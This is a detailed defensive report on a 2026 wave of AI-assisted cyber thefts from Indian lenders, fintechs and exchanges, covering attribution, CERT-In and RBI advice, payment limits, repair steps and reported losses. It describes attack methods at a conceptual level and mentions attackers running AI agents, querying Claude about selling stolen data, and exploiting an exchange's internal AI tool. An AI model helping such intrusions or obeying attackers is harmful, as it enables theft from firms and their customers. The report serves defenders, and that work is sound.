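| Accounts | Both intrusions use the same login with an AI company | Several customers of a reseller may appear as one |
| Code | Both victims find the same unpublished change to ARTEX, with the same mistake in it | The author may have sold or shared it |
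| Money | Both thefts pay into the same mule accounts | One mule network may work for several gangs |

Servers and accounts have already helped investigators link attacks. CrowdStrike grouped the Korean attacks because they led to the same address. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes another campaign, in which identifiers in the logs of AI sessions showed that attacks on different countries came from the same infrastructure. A bank's own records would not normally contain such identifiers, so investigators have to find the attacker's server or get help from the AI company.

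Shared code is less reliable evidence of who is behind an attack. CrowdStrike found that North Korean groups exchange tools and infrastructure, but it treats them as separate because they operate differently. It used to track three of them under one name, Labyrinth Chollima.

The stolen money may be the best lead in the Indian thefts. Hindustan Times reported that it passed through mule accounts at various banks, and each of those banks has records of who opened the account and where the money went next. If the money from five lenders all ended up with the same person buying cryptocurrency, that would be strong evidence that the thefts were connected. The evidence would be even stronger if the same server had controlled the intrusions, because unrelated groups are unlikely to share both a mule network and a hacking server.

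### One attacker or several

Some features of the campaign suggest a single group, but separate groups could also explain them. Attackers returned to firms that had made incomplete repairs, sometimes within days, and the thefts involved small test payments and took place on quiet weekends. Any thief might sensibly test with small payments and attack on weekends, and a second group could find the hole that the first had used.

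The variety of victims and tools suggests more than one group. Getting a lender's software to approve false loans takes different knowledge from stealing the keys to a crypto wallet, and thieves need different contacts to launder rupees than to launder cryptocurrency. CERT-In named several tools, but one group could easily use them all. IANS refers to "threat actors" in the plural, although that may just be a journalist's wording.

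More people were also making such attacks. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. More attackers means a greater chance that unconnected ones will reach the same poorly protected lenders. The name Crafty Falcon is fairly likely to cover several groups, one of which may be responsible for many of the early payment thefts.

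The Korean attacker is an obvious suspect for some of the Indian thefts because they used ARTEX against financial firms in the same weeks, apparently for money. But they had to ask Claude where to sell stolen data, so they probably did not have a network of Indian mule accounts ready to receive several crore rupees. Vapor Panda is an even less likely suspect, since CrowdStrike describes it breaking into ministries and reading email, and reports no thefts of money.

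## The defences CERT-In recommended and why some firms were attacked again

A firm can defend itself against Crafty Falcon without knowing who is behind the name, because every step of the thefts depends on something the firm or its bank controls. Some of the measures CERT-In and I4C recommended keep attackers out, and others reduce what they can steal once inside. Payment limits are probably the best value for a small firm, since they work even when nobody is awake to notice the attack.

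### Unused interfaces, test systems and late updates

I4C told financial institutions to keep a complete list of the APIs they use for payments and to switch off any that are old, unused or only for testing, according to Free Press Journal. A firm can't switch off an API it has forgotten. A lender might have one payout API for its current app, another for an app it withdrew in 2023, and a trial version that a contractor built for a new partner bank. If the lender has forgotten the last two and they still accept instructions, a thief can use them to pay out real money, and staff are unlikely to be watching.

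Test systems are harder to get rid of, because a lender needs somewhere to try out new software, including security updates. But it can move them to a private network that only staff and chosen contractors can reach, so that attackers scanning the internet won't find them. No password or token from the test system should work on the live one, and the lender can check this by trying them all. If the test system needs realistic data, the live system can send it a nightly file with the names and account numbers changed, so that the test system doesn't need an open connection into the live one.

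In its May Blueprint, CERT-In (2026) lists vulnerability and exposure management among nine areas for firms to work on. Crafty Falcon exploited new flaws so quickly that internet-facing systems need fixes within a day or so. Firms often delay updates because they can break working software, and waiting is sensible for an internal accounting program. For a website, the lender can switch off the affected feature until it has tested the fix. Switching off payslip uploads for an afternoon would delay some loan applications, but it would prevent anyone from using the flaw to get in.

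### Checks on who asks for a payment

The altered apps and borrowed addresses worked because the victims' systems accepted any request that looked right. A lender can fix much of this by having its server ignore the payment details in the request and take the amount and account number from the lender's own loan records. Even if a thief used an altered app to request ₹1.9 lakh repeatedly, the server would pay only the approved ₹20,000, once, to the borrower's account.

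The bank needs a similar way to check the lender. Since an access token works for whoever holds it, the bank can also require the lender's server to sign each instruction with a secret key. The lender can keep that key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder then can't copy the key to his own computer, but he can still get instructions signed while he controls the server connected to the device.

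Lists of approved internet addresses remain useful if firms remove shared services from them. A content-acceleration service needs to fetch a lender's public web pages but does not need to contact the payout API, so the lender can accept the service's address for the pages and refuse it for the API.

### Cloud permissions and logs

CERT-In's November advice on cloud systems was more specific. Poireault reports that the agency told firms to let only approved users, programs and accounts run cloud management and serverless tools. Suppose 25 employees of a lender can send commands to all its servers, and the lender cuts this to three. An intruder who steals one of the 25 logins at random now has a 12% chance of getting one that can still send those commands. A careful intruder would target those three employees, so they need better protection than anyone else.

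The agency also recommended "least-privilege" roles, which give each program only the permissions it needs, and protection for the instance metadata service, which gives cloud servers temporary credentials. An attacker who tricks a badly written website into contacting this service can steal those credentials. If the website's role includes permission to change the payout software, the attacker can then change it too.

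Another measure restricts the outside addresses a server may contact. A payout server might need to reach only two banks and a credit bureau, so the firm can block everything else. An intruder who got onto the server would then have trouble downloading tools or sending out copied data.

To catch intruders who get past these restrictions, CERT-In recommended collecting cloud audit logs in one place and watching them in real time. An intruder can delete the records on a server he controls, but not the copies that the server has already sent to a separate account. Poireault lists the events that should raise an alert:

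- someone runs a command on a server remotely
- someone changes the code of a serverless function
- someone creates a new role, user or access key

New access keys deserve particular attention because an intruder may create one as a spare, to use after the firm changes the stolen password. Legitimate administrators do all these things too, so a firm that makes 200 changes a week will get a lot of alerts about its own staff. It can reduce these alerts by having administrators register planned work in advance and sending alerts only for unregistered changes.

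### Nights, weekends and holidays

Because the attackers preferred quiet periods, CERT-In recommended round-the-clock monitoring, with more staff and lower alert thresholds on weekends and holidays. For example, a lender that normally investigates after 50 failed logins in an hour might investigate after ten on Diwali, when few employees have any reason to log in.

Lower thresholds produce more false alarms, so the extra staff are essential. If alerts rise from five a night to 40, and each takes ten minutes to check, one person needs six hours and 40 minutes to check them all. An intruder who gets in at midnight could finish the attack before that person reached the alert about it.

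Whoever is on duty also needs permission to suspend payouts without first reaching a manager. I4C asked security, transaction monitoring and IT staff to coordinate closely, which should help them spot an attack. The security team may see a strange login at 2 a.m. and the payments team a strange transfer at 3 a.m., and neither may look serious until someone connects the two.

### Limits on payments

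I4C mostly recommended payment controls. It advised institutions to set daily and per-transaction limits, verify recipients' names and accounts, and watch for unusually fast transactions.

Checking a name against an account catches typing mistakes and careless thieves. But a thief who controls the payout software can supply the mule's real name, and the bank will confirm the match. The lender therefore also has to check that the account holder has an approved loan.

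The usefulness of a speed alert depends on what it measures. In the invented theft from Example Finance described earlier, an alert based on the lender's average pace over a full day would have missed the thieves. An alert that compared the pace of lending with a normal Sunday at 2 a.m. would probably have caught them, because few people borrow at that hour. An alert for several loans to the same account would have caught them when they sent a second loan to the same mule account.

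### An invented example of limits

This example is also invented and uses the same lender, which makes 4,000 loans a day averaging ₹25,000 and limits each automatic payment to ₹2 lakh (₹200,000). At 12.50 a.m. on a Sunday, thieves send ₹1 to each of their mule accounts, and every payment arrives. The payout account holds ₹30 crore, and nobody will check it until Tuesday morning because Monday is a holiday.

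The table gives the most the thieves could take if they acted before real borrowers used the money. Each row adds a rule to those above it.

| Rule | Maximum loss, 30 mule accounts | Maximum loss, 1,500 mule accounts | Cost to real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹2 lakh per payment | ₹30 crore | ₹30 crore | Almost none |
| ₹2 lakh per beneficiary per week | ₹60 lakh | ₹30 crore | About 50 people a week wait for approval of a second loan |
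| ₹12 crore a day, after which payouts stop until a manager restarts them | ₹60 lakh | ₹12 crore | On a day with ₹15 crore of demand, 1,200 people may have to wait |
| Only ₹1 to a new beneficiary for 24 hours, while a person checks the account | ₹30 | ₹1,500 | If 40% of borrowers are new, 1,600 people a day wait a day |

The limit on each payment doesn't protect the account by itself, because thieves can empty it with 1,500 payments of ₹2 lakh. The limit per beneficiary cuts the loss by 98% if the thieves have 30 mule accounts. They can get around it by recruiting more mules, but that costs money and gives more banks a chance to notice suspicious activity.

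The daily cap works only if a person has to restart payouts. If it reset automatically at midnight, it would delay the theft without reducing it, because thieves with 1,500 accounts could take ₹12 crore on Sunday, another ₹12 crore on Monday, and the last ₹6 crore early on Tuesday.

The delay also fails if nobody checks the new accounts on Sunday, because the thieves can wait until 12.50 a.m. on Monday and take as much as they could have without it. Anyone who checked them would find 30 or 1,500 new beneficiaries with no loan applications.

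The delay can also lose a lender business, because so many of its customers are new. Someone borrowing for a hospital bill may go to a competitor rather than wait a day. Example Finance could compromise by paying new borrowers up to ₹10,000 immediately and the rest after the check. It could then lose at most ₹3 lakh to 30 mule accounts, or ₹1.5 crore to 1,500. A payment aggregator would lose much less business from a delay, since it pays the same shops every day and rarely adds a new one.

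All these figures hold only if the thieves can't change the limits. An intruder who controls the lender's own payout software may be able to raise any limits set there. The lender's bank should therefore enforce at least the daily cap. I4C also asked banks to check the access they give to NBFCs, and a bank could agree the limits with each lender during that check.

### Records outside the payment system

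When a thief has altered the records that determine who gets paid, limits reduce the loss but don't prevent it, because each false payment looks normal. CERT-In's 20 November advice covers such cases. KBY Technologies' *CERT-In Advisory* (2026) reports that CERT-In told organisations that pay through a technology provider to compare payment instructions with an independent record that nobody can alter through the provider's systems.

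A company that pays 900 suppliers through a provider, for example, could have its finance department keep its own copy of the suppliers' bank details on a computer with no connection to the provider, and compare it with the provider's copy before each payment run. If an intruder has replaced a supplier's account number with a money mule's, the two copies won't match. A check after the money leaves would find the theft too late to prevent it.

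CERT-In also asked for independent verification of high-risk changes, such as new beneficiaries, payment instructions and approval arrangements. For example, if a caterer appears to send new bank details, an employee could phone to confirm them, using the number in the original contract because the one in the supplier file may belong to a thief.

According to KBY Technologies, CERT-In warned that requiring several approvals inside one provider's system may not help if an attacker has compromised that system. An attacker who can edit the list of approvers can add three false ones almost as easily as one.

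CERT-In asked providers to keep their clients' systems apart, restrict administrators' accounts, and monitor changes to payment records alongside the approvals and payments that follow. It also advised clients to agree with their providers in advance on who can see the logs, how to suspend payments, and when the provider must tell them about a break-in that may affect them. Otherwise, a client that notices a false payment on a Sunday may be unable to reach anyone at the provider.

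### Wallets

Crypto exchanges can use the same kinds of limit, but they have no bank to enforce them, so the system that signs transfers has to cap the amount sent each day and delay transfers to new addresses. Changing those rules should require approval from people an attacker can't reach through the exchange's servers, just as the keys to a cold wallet can't be reached that way. The delay would also apply to customers who urgently want to move coins to a new wallet.

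After a break-in, an exchange also has to replace the keys to its customers' deposit addresses. Moving the existing coins to a new wallet isn't enough, because customers may keep sending coins to old addresses they have saved. Anyone who copied the old keys can take each deposit as it arrives. The exchange has to give every customer a new address, then watch the old ones and try to move any late deposits before the thief does.

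### The second attacks

CERT-In blamed the repeat attacks on "incomplete remediation", according to Poireault. The firms that received the restricted warning in early October had about four weeks to make repairs before the November advisory.

The explanation is plausible, but after a second break-in almost any firm's repairs will look incomplete. CERT-In's phrase could describe a careless lender that knew about an exposed test server and left it running. It could also describe one that fixed everything it knew about but missed a web shell the attackers had hidden, and that lender may have lacked the skill or evidence to find it.

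IANS reports that in several cases the attackers returned to firms that had not fully fixed known weaknesses. This supports the view that some victims, though not necessarily all, were at fault for being attacked again. The title of the October warning mentioned only payment and disbursement APIs, so some firms may have focused on those more than on the test systems through which the attackers usually got in.

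Firms also have commercial reasons to stop too early. A lender that suspends payouts loses business every day, so its managers will want to reopen as soon as they have fixed the obvious vulnerability. The attackers deleted records, which makes this worse, because a firm that can't see what they did may conclude they did very little.

### What a complete repair requires

After a break-in, a firm should first copy its logs and the affected servers, since repairs can destroy evidence. It then has to find out how the attackers got in, which systems they reached, and what they could have copied. If records are missing, it should assume that the attackers read every password stored on any system they entered.

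The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that CERT-In found some of those passwords in the histories of public code repositories, which keep old versions of the code. If a programmer deletes a password from the current version, anyone can still read it in an older one, so the firm also has to disable the password.

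Changing a password may also leave old tokens valid, so the firm has to cancel them separately. A thief who logged in on Friday and received a 30-day token may be able to use it until it expires, even if the firm changes the password on Monday.

A fairly diligent firm may replace nearly all the credentials and still leave an intruder a way back in. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder could have copied 40 credentials and the firm has a 95% chance of finding and replacing each one. If the chances are independent, the firm has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of replacing all 40. Even at 99% for each credential, the chance is only about 67%. An AI agent can try all 40 old credentials in a few minutes, with little effort from the attackers.

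The attackers may also have created their own access, which changing passwords would not remove. The firm needs to look for web shells, altered serverless functions, and unfamiliar users, access keys and scheduled tasks. Rebuilding a server from clean software is safer than searching it for hidden programs. Restoring a backup is risky unless the firm knows when the break-in began, because a backup made after that date may contain the web shell.

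If a firm replaces its passwords while an intruder is still on the server that stores them, the intruder can copy the new ones. The firm should therefore cut off outside access, remove what the intruder left, and only then issue new credentials, preferably all on the same day.

Finally, someone who did not do the repairs should try to repeat the attack. The tester would try to reach the test server from the internet, use the old passwords and tokens, and send an unauthorised ₹1 payment. If the payment arrives, the repairs have failed. The Blueprint also includes "continuous security validation" among its areas, and this test is worth repeating whenever the firm changes its payment software.

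All this could easily take several weeks, and the attackers sometimes returned within days. Meanwhile, a lender can ask its bank for a very low daily cap and have employees approve every payout by hand. A lender that normally makes 4,000 loans a day might manage only a few hundred, but it could stay open.

### What a small lender can afford

CERT-In's Blueprint encourages organisations to decide what to do first based on how critical a system is, what it depends on, and the current threats. For a small lender, the payout software and anything that can reach it should come first.

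IANS quotes CERT-In's advice that organisations reviewing their access controls and monitoring should allow for AI-driven attack tools, which can shorten the time between stages of an attack. The costs in this table are rough estimates for a lender with a small technical team.

| Measure | Cost to a small lender | Use against an attack that takes hours |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off unused APIs and hide test systems | A few days' work | Good, because it needs no reaction |
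| Limits that the bank enforces | Little money, some delayed loans | Good, though thieves can still take up to the limit |
| Match each payout to an approved loan | Several weeks of programming | Good, unless thieves can alter the loan records |
| Separate and replace credentials | Days to weeks, with some interruptions | Good if the firm finishes before the attack |
| Central cloud logs with alerts | A monthly fee and time to check alerts | Poor unless an alert stops payouts or wakes someone |
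| Staff on duty at all hours | At least five full-time employees | Good only if they can suspend payouts themselves |

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and at least five to cover holidays and illness. A lender with 30 employees is unlikely to hire five more to keep watch. It could pay an outside company that monitors many clients, but that company would need authority to stop payouts and a clear rule for when to do so.

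A cheaper option is for the lender to set its software to suspend all payouts automatically if, for example, five payments in an hour have no matching loan. A false alarm that lasted an hour would delay about 170 loans at a lender the size of Example Finance. Even once a month, that delay would be tolerable for a lender that might otherwise lose ₹30 crore over a long weekend.

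## Reported losses and the response of industry, authorities and media

Newspapers reported that thieves took more than ₹300 crore (roughly $30 million) from Indian NBFCs in about three months of 2026. This is the closest thing to a national figure, since CERT-In is not known to have given a total in its November advisory. No public list shows which thefts the figure includes.

### The national total and the Delhi cases

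Mathrubhumi reported the ₹300 crore figure on 29 October, before CERT-In named Crafty Falcon. Madhyamam (2026), another Malayalam newspaper, gave the same figure on 16 November for the previous three months. A day later, Dainik Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, attributed it to sources in the Delhi Police, who counted more than 150 complaints from NBFCs nationwide.

Three newspaper reports gave the total stolen as "more than ₹300 crore", although the thefts continued between late October and mid-November and the total should have grown. The phrase would still be true of a larger sum, but the newspapers may well have been repeating one early estimate, so the three reports are not much better evidence than one.

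Dainik Jagran reports that hackers took more than ₹65 crore from 12 finance companies in and around Delhi in the same three months. This figure is firmer than the national total because it is based on 12 registered police cases. The police sources treated these cases as part of the national total, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

The 12 companies lost an average of about ₹5.4 crore each. If the national figures are right, the average loss in the other complaints was about ₹1.7 crore. The Delhi Police's cyber unit may have taken on mostly large cases, or some of the other complaints may involve thefts that mostly failed.

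The police sources described a nationwide syndicate and the use of AI hacking tools, but they did not identify Crafty Falcon. Their account of the method is still fairly close to CERT-In's. The thieves opened accounts with their victims' cloud providers, because the victims' firewalls trusted those providers' addresses. They then sent false instructions to pay out loans.

According to Dainik Jagran, the thieves' malware stayed hidden for seven or eight days, collecting details of loans that the company had approved but not yet paid. This fits less well with CERT-In's estimate that AI tools had cut the time from entry to damage to a few hours. The thieves may have been waiting for enough unpaid loans to build up, or the Delhi cases may involve different people.

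The thieves replaced the borrower's account number with a mule's on approved loans that had not yet been paid out. A lender that checked only whether an approved loan existed would have paid the mule, so lenders also need to compare the account number with the borrower's.

### Thefts from individual companies

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported on 17 September that hackers had taken ₹2.42 crore from a fintech company in Noida, next to Delhi. They used the company's API portal and sent the money to 58 accounts at 28 banks.

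VK Venture, a fintech firm near Mumbai, lost ₹1.98 crore in 57 transfers within 94 minutes. Assainar reports in *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* that the company discovered the transfers on 2 October, a national holiday, after its settlements to retailers stopped going through. The settlements may have failed because the thieves had emptied the account that funded them.

A week later, two non-bank lenders in Mumbai lost about $2 million in more than 700 instant transfers from accounts at ICICI Bank. VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a police complaint that hackers had compromised the API link used to send loan instructions to the bank. The thefts took place on 8 and 9 October, and CERT-In issued its warning about payment APIs on the 9th. The thefts are probably part of the campaign, although they happened on a Thursday and a Friday.

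Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender (one that specialises in very small loans), lost about ₹7.8 crore in fraudulent payments to 82 accounts on Sunday 1 November. Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* (2026) draws on the company's regulatory filing. Spandana filed a complaint on the national cybercrime portal the same day, stopped the affected services, and asked its bank to reverse the payments and freeze the accounts that received them. It was also filing a claim on its cyber fraud insurance.

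The thefts from lenders mostly involved the companies' own money. At a payments bank based in Navi Mumbai, however, thieves diverted ₹1.56 crore from 215 customers in 523 transactions. Assainar reports that the bank refunded the customers and froze about ₹18 lakh still in its internal accounts. Police have not publicly linked this theft to Crafty Falcon.

| Reported theft | Loss | Basis | Possible overlap |
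|---|---|---|---|
| NBFCs across India, about three months | More than ₹300 crore | Police sources and press | Includes the Delhi cases |
| 12 companies in and around Delhi, same period | More than ₹65 crore | 12 police cases | Part of the national total |
| Noida fintech firm, reported 17 September | ₹2.42 crore | Press report | May be one of the 12 |
| VK Venture, discovered 2 October | ₹1.98 crore | Police | May be in the national total |
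| Two Mumbai lenders, 8–9 October | About $2 million | Police complaint | Probably in the national total |
| Spandana Sphoorty, 1 November | ₹7.8 crore | Company filing | Too late for the October report, but may be in the November ones |
| Niyogin Fintech, 9 and 12 November | ₹5.23 crore | Police complaint | None, because the company discovered it after the totals appeared |

The individual thefts that could be part of the national total add up to about ₹30 crore, or a tenth of it. Outsiders can do little to check the rest. Press accounts don't attribute any of these thefts to Crafty Falcon by name, and Spandana said the identities of those involved were still under investigation.

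### The Niyogin Fintech case

Niyogin Fintech is an NBFC that makes personal and business loans, many of them to customers of other companies' apps. Its software sent the details of each loan to its account at AU Small Finance Bank through an API. Unlike the invented lender in the earlier examples, Niyogin had its staff authorise the payments on the bank's website before the bank paid.

Apraj's *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm's Network* describes a theft from Niyogin, based on the company's police complaint. According to the complaint, hackers got into Niyogin's network on 9 and 12 November and used APIs to create 21 payments on its bank's website, where there were about 300 other transactions. The 21 payments did not correspond to any loans. A senior executive gave a one-time password for authorising the payments to an assistant manager, who allegedly entered it without checking them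 properly. The bank sent ₹5.23 crore to accounts at nine other banks.

A one-time password is good evidence that someone with authority approved a payment, but not that anyone read the payment details. Checking 321 payments at a minute each would take more than five hours. Employees who have to approve long lists of mostly genuine loans will probably start to trust the list.

Niyogin found the 21 false payments on 25 November, when it compared the payments the bank had made with the loans the company had approved. This was 16 days after the first false payments and 13 days after the last. If Niyogin had made this comparison on the evening of 9 November, it would probably have prevented the thefts of 12 November. Spandana, by contrast, contacted the authorities on the day of the theft, when its bank had a much better chance of freezing the money.

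The case also shows that a firm's security certificates may reveal little about its payment controls. The complaint lists firewalls, antivirus software, penetration tests, regular key replacement, and compliance with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. None of these would necessarily prevent an employee from approving a false payment.

Apraj does not mention AI or Crafty Falcon. The false instructions sent through an API fit CERT-In's warning. The first date was the day after Diwali, but 12 November was an ordinary Thursday. Niyogin could have been a victim of the same campaign or of thieves who had read about it.

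### Arrests and frozen money

According to Dainik Jagran, the Delhi Police arrested 20 people in the 12 local cases, all for helping to create or supply mule accounts. A supplier may be able to identify who paid for the accounts, but the police have not announced any arrests for breaking into a lender's systems.

The police also froze ₹18 crore, about 28% of the Delhi losses, before the thieves could withdraw it as cash or convert it to cryptocurrency. The companies still have to get the frozen money back, and the other ₹47 crore or so may be gone.

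Mumbai's East Region Cyber Police registered a case after Niyogin's complaint. The Navi Mumbai police did the same for VK Venture and began tracing the accounts that had received its money. Insurers may cover some of the losses, as Spandana hopes.

### What the Reserve Bank did

The RBI licenses and supervises lenders, so it can put more pressure on them than CERT-In's advisories can. The RBI acted before CERT-In named Crafty Falcon. On 19 October it sent an advisory to banks, payment operators, other regulated firms and their suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026), which relays a report in The Economic Times.

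The RBI told these firms that after any exposure of credentials or confirmed break-in, they should treat their systems as compromised until a forensic review cleared them. This addresses the repeat attacks directly, though a review lasting weeks would be expensive for a small firm.

In late October, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the RBI had asked banks to investigate weaknesses in the APIs that connect them to non-bank lenders and fintech firms. It also asked them for proof that they were complying with existing rules and for details of how they were preparing for AI-related risks. One of the three, a consultant to large banks, said implementation of the existing rules was lagging. The same week, CERT-In trained 300 officials from more than 55 financial institutions.

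The RBI issued a new rulebook for non-bank payment operators in early November. Kawale (2026), in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*, reports that the rulebook combines the cybersecurity requirements for these firms and includes annual system audits. It also covers companies that run the switching systems for cash machines.

These rules are for payment operators, so they would not directly cover a lender such as Niyogin. On 18 November, the RBI asked banks and NBFCs to strengthen their API controls, monitor transfers and tighten safeguards for outside suppliers, according to Business Standard's *RBI asks lenders to tighten API security amid rising cyberattack risks* (2026). Five days later, its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, urged NBFCs to improve their cybersecurity, according to Business Standard's *RBI Governor urges NBFCs to strengthen cyber defences,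 responsible lending* (2026). He also raised other concerns, such as fair debt collection.

The emphasis on the links between firms is sensible. A person aware of the regulator's thinking told Reuters that hackers saw smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their suppliers as "softer targets". A bank with excellent security can still pay out crores of rupees if attackers get into a lender's systems through a forgotten test server and send the bank a false instruction.

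### How banks, fintech firms and exchanges responded

Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) reported on 11 November that banks were tightening checks on the payouts fintech firms make through them and on how those firms take on new merchants. Checks on new merchants could stop a thief from posing as a shop to collect false settlements, but would do much less against someone who had taken over an established firm's software.

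Financial companies also began hiring chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's cyber defences. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) attributes this to closer scrutiny by the RBI and reports a shortage of skilled people. If large banks and small lenders compete for the same few specialists, the banks will usually hire them, and the lenders that most need help may be left without any.

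The news site Cointelegraph asked the crypto exchanges CoinDCX, CoinSwitch, WazirX, ZebPay and Mudrex for comment on CERT-In's warning, but none of them appears to have replied publicly. An exchange that had suffered no attack would also have reason to avoid appearing in an article about stolen wallet keys, so their silence doesn't suggest that they had lost money.

### Stronger models and repeated audits

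Two people from the crypto industry had argued that AI required a change in defences, but they spoke before the November warning and so were not responding to Crafty Falcon.

Michael Coates of the Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain, argued that defenders need the strongest AI models. This argument is strongest when attackers are looking for unknown flaws. Much blockchain software is public and controls money directly, so whoever finds a flaw first can fix it or use it to steal. An attacker with a better model than the defender is more likely to find it first.

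The argument is weaker for the lenders. CERT-In found conventional weaknesses, such as passwords shared between test and live systems, which a firm can discover without the best available model. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, which was not the strongest available at the time. Some Indian victims had also been warned but had not finished their repairs, so they needed time, staff and money at least as much as a better way to find flaws.

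If AI companies make their best models widely available for security work, some criminals will probably get access by posing as defenders. Attackers can also exploit a defender's own AI, as they did when they used Binance's internal tool to reach other engineers' computers. An exchange could reduce that danger by letting the model read code and suggest fixes without giving it access to the systems that sign withdrawals.

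Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, argued that a single audit is no longer enough. CERT-In gave similar advice in its May Blueprint. If a lender updates its payment software every week but is audited once a year, the auditor checks only one of 52 versions. The auditor's certificate that Indian crypto companies need has the same weakness, because a certificate issued in March is poor evidence about a server connected to the internet in June.

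More audits can still be a poor use of a small firm's money. An audit only identifies problems, so a lender that has not fixed those found in the last one will gain little from another. Niyogin lost ₹5.23 crore despite having had penetration tests. It would have gained more from comparing its payments with its loans every day, which is much cheaper than a weekly audit. For most lenders, automatic daily checks of payments and exposed systems, with a full audit after major changes, would be a reasonable compromise.

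### How the press described the warning

News outlets emphasised different victims. Basis Desk's *CERT-In Warns Crypto Exchanges of AI Attack Group* (2026), from a crypto news site that labels the article as AI-generated, led with exchanges and stolen wallet keys. This emphasis was accurate but selective, because Poireault lists exchanges last among the firms in the advisory, and the thefts that Indian companies and police have documented in this period are mostly of rupees.

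Indian outlets tended to lead with banks and lenders. IANS lists banks among the victims, but Poireault's summary, the most detailed account of the advisory, does not.

The mention of banks may have come from the separate I4C advisory, which the press reported at the same time. webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that I4C and CERT-In had noticed a trend of attacks on banks, NBFCs and fintech companies. A journalist covering both warnings could easily have combined them. CERT-In therefore warned about attacks on banks, but probably did not name them among Crafty Falcon's victims. The difference matters to depositors, who might otherwise think the thieves were emptying savings accounts at large banks.

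IANS made that misunderstanding more likely by ending its article with recent "cyberattacks" on three lenders: State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty. Only Spandana had reported stolen money, and that theft happened on 1 November, not in October as IANS wrote. State Bank was investigating the exposure of 3,897 customer records. AU Small Finance Bank was investigating a possible leak of vehicle loan customers' data from an outside platform and said its banking systems were unaffected, according to Business Standard's *AU Small Finance Bank probes potential data leak on Salesforce platform* (2026). Neither bank's case resembles the payment thefts in CERT-In's warning.

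Dainik Jagran's headline also attributes the whole ₹65 crore to thieves using AI, while its article reports only that they used AI hacking tools as well as other methods. Neither makes clear whether AI played a part in all 12 thefts or in only two or three.

The security press paid more attention to the tools and their links to China. Poireault wrote that Chinese attackers were behind most earlier campaigns with them, which was the magazine's own observation, and added that the tools are publicly available. Some general newspapers did not distinguish between the tools and their users. Tamil Murasu (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper in Singapore, reported a "Chinese connection" in its headline, although its summary refers to software with links to China. Mathrubhumi had gone further a week earlier by blaming Chinese hackers for the whole ₹300 crore, although the thefts behind that total had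 not been publicly linked to a single attacker.
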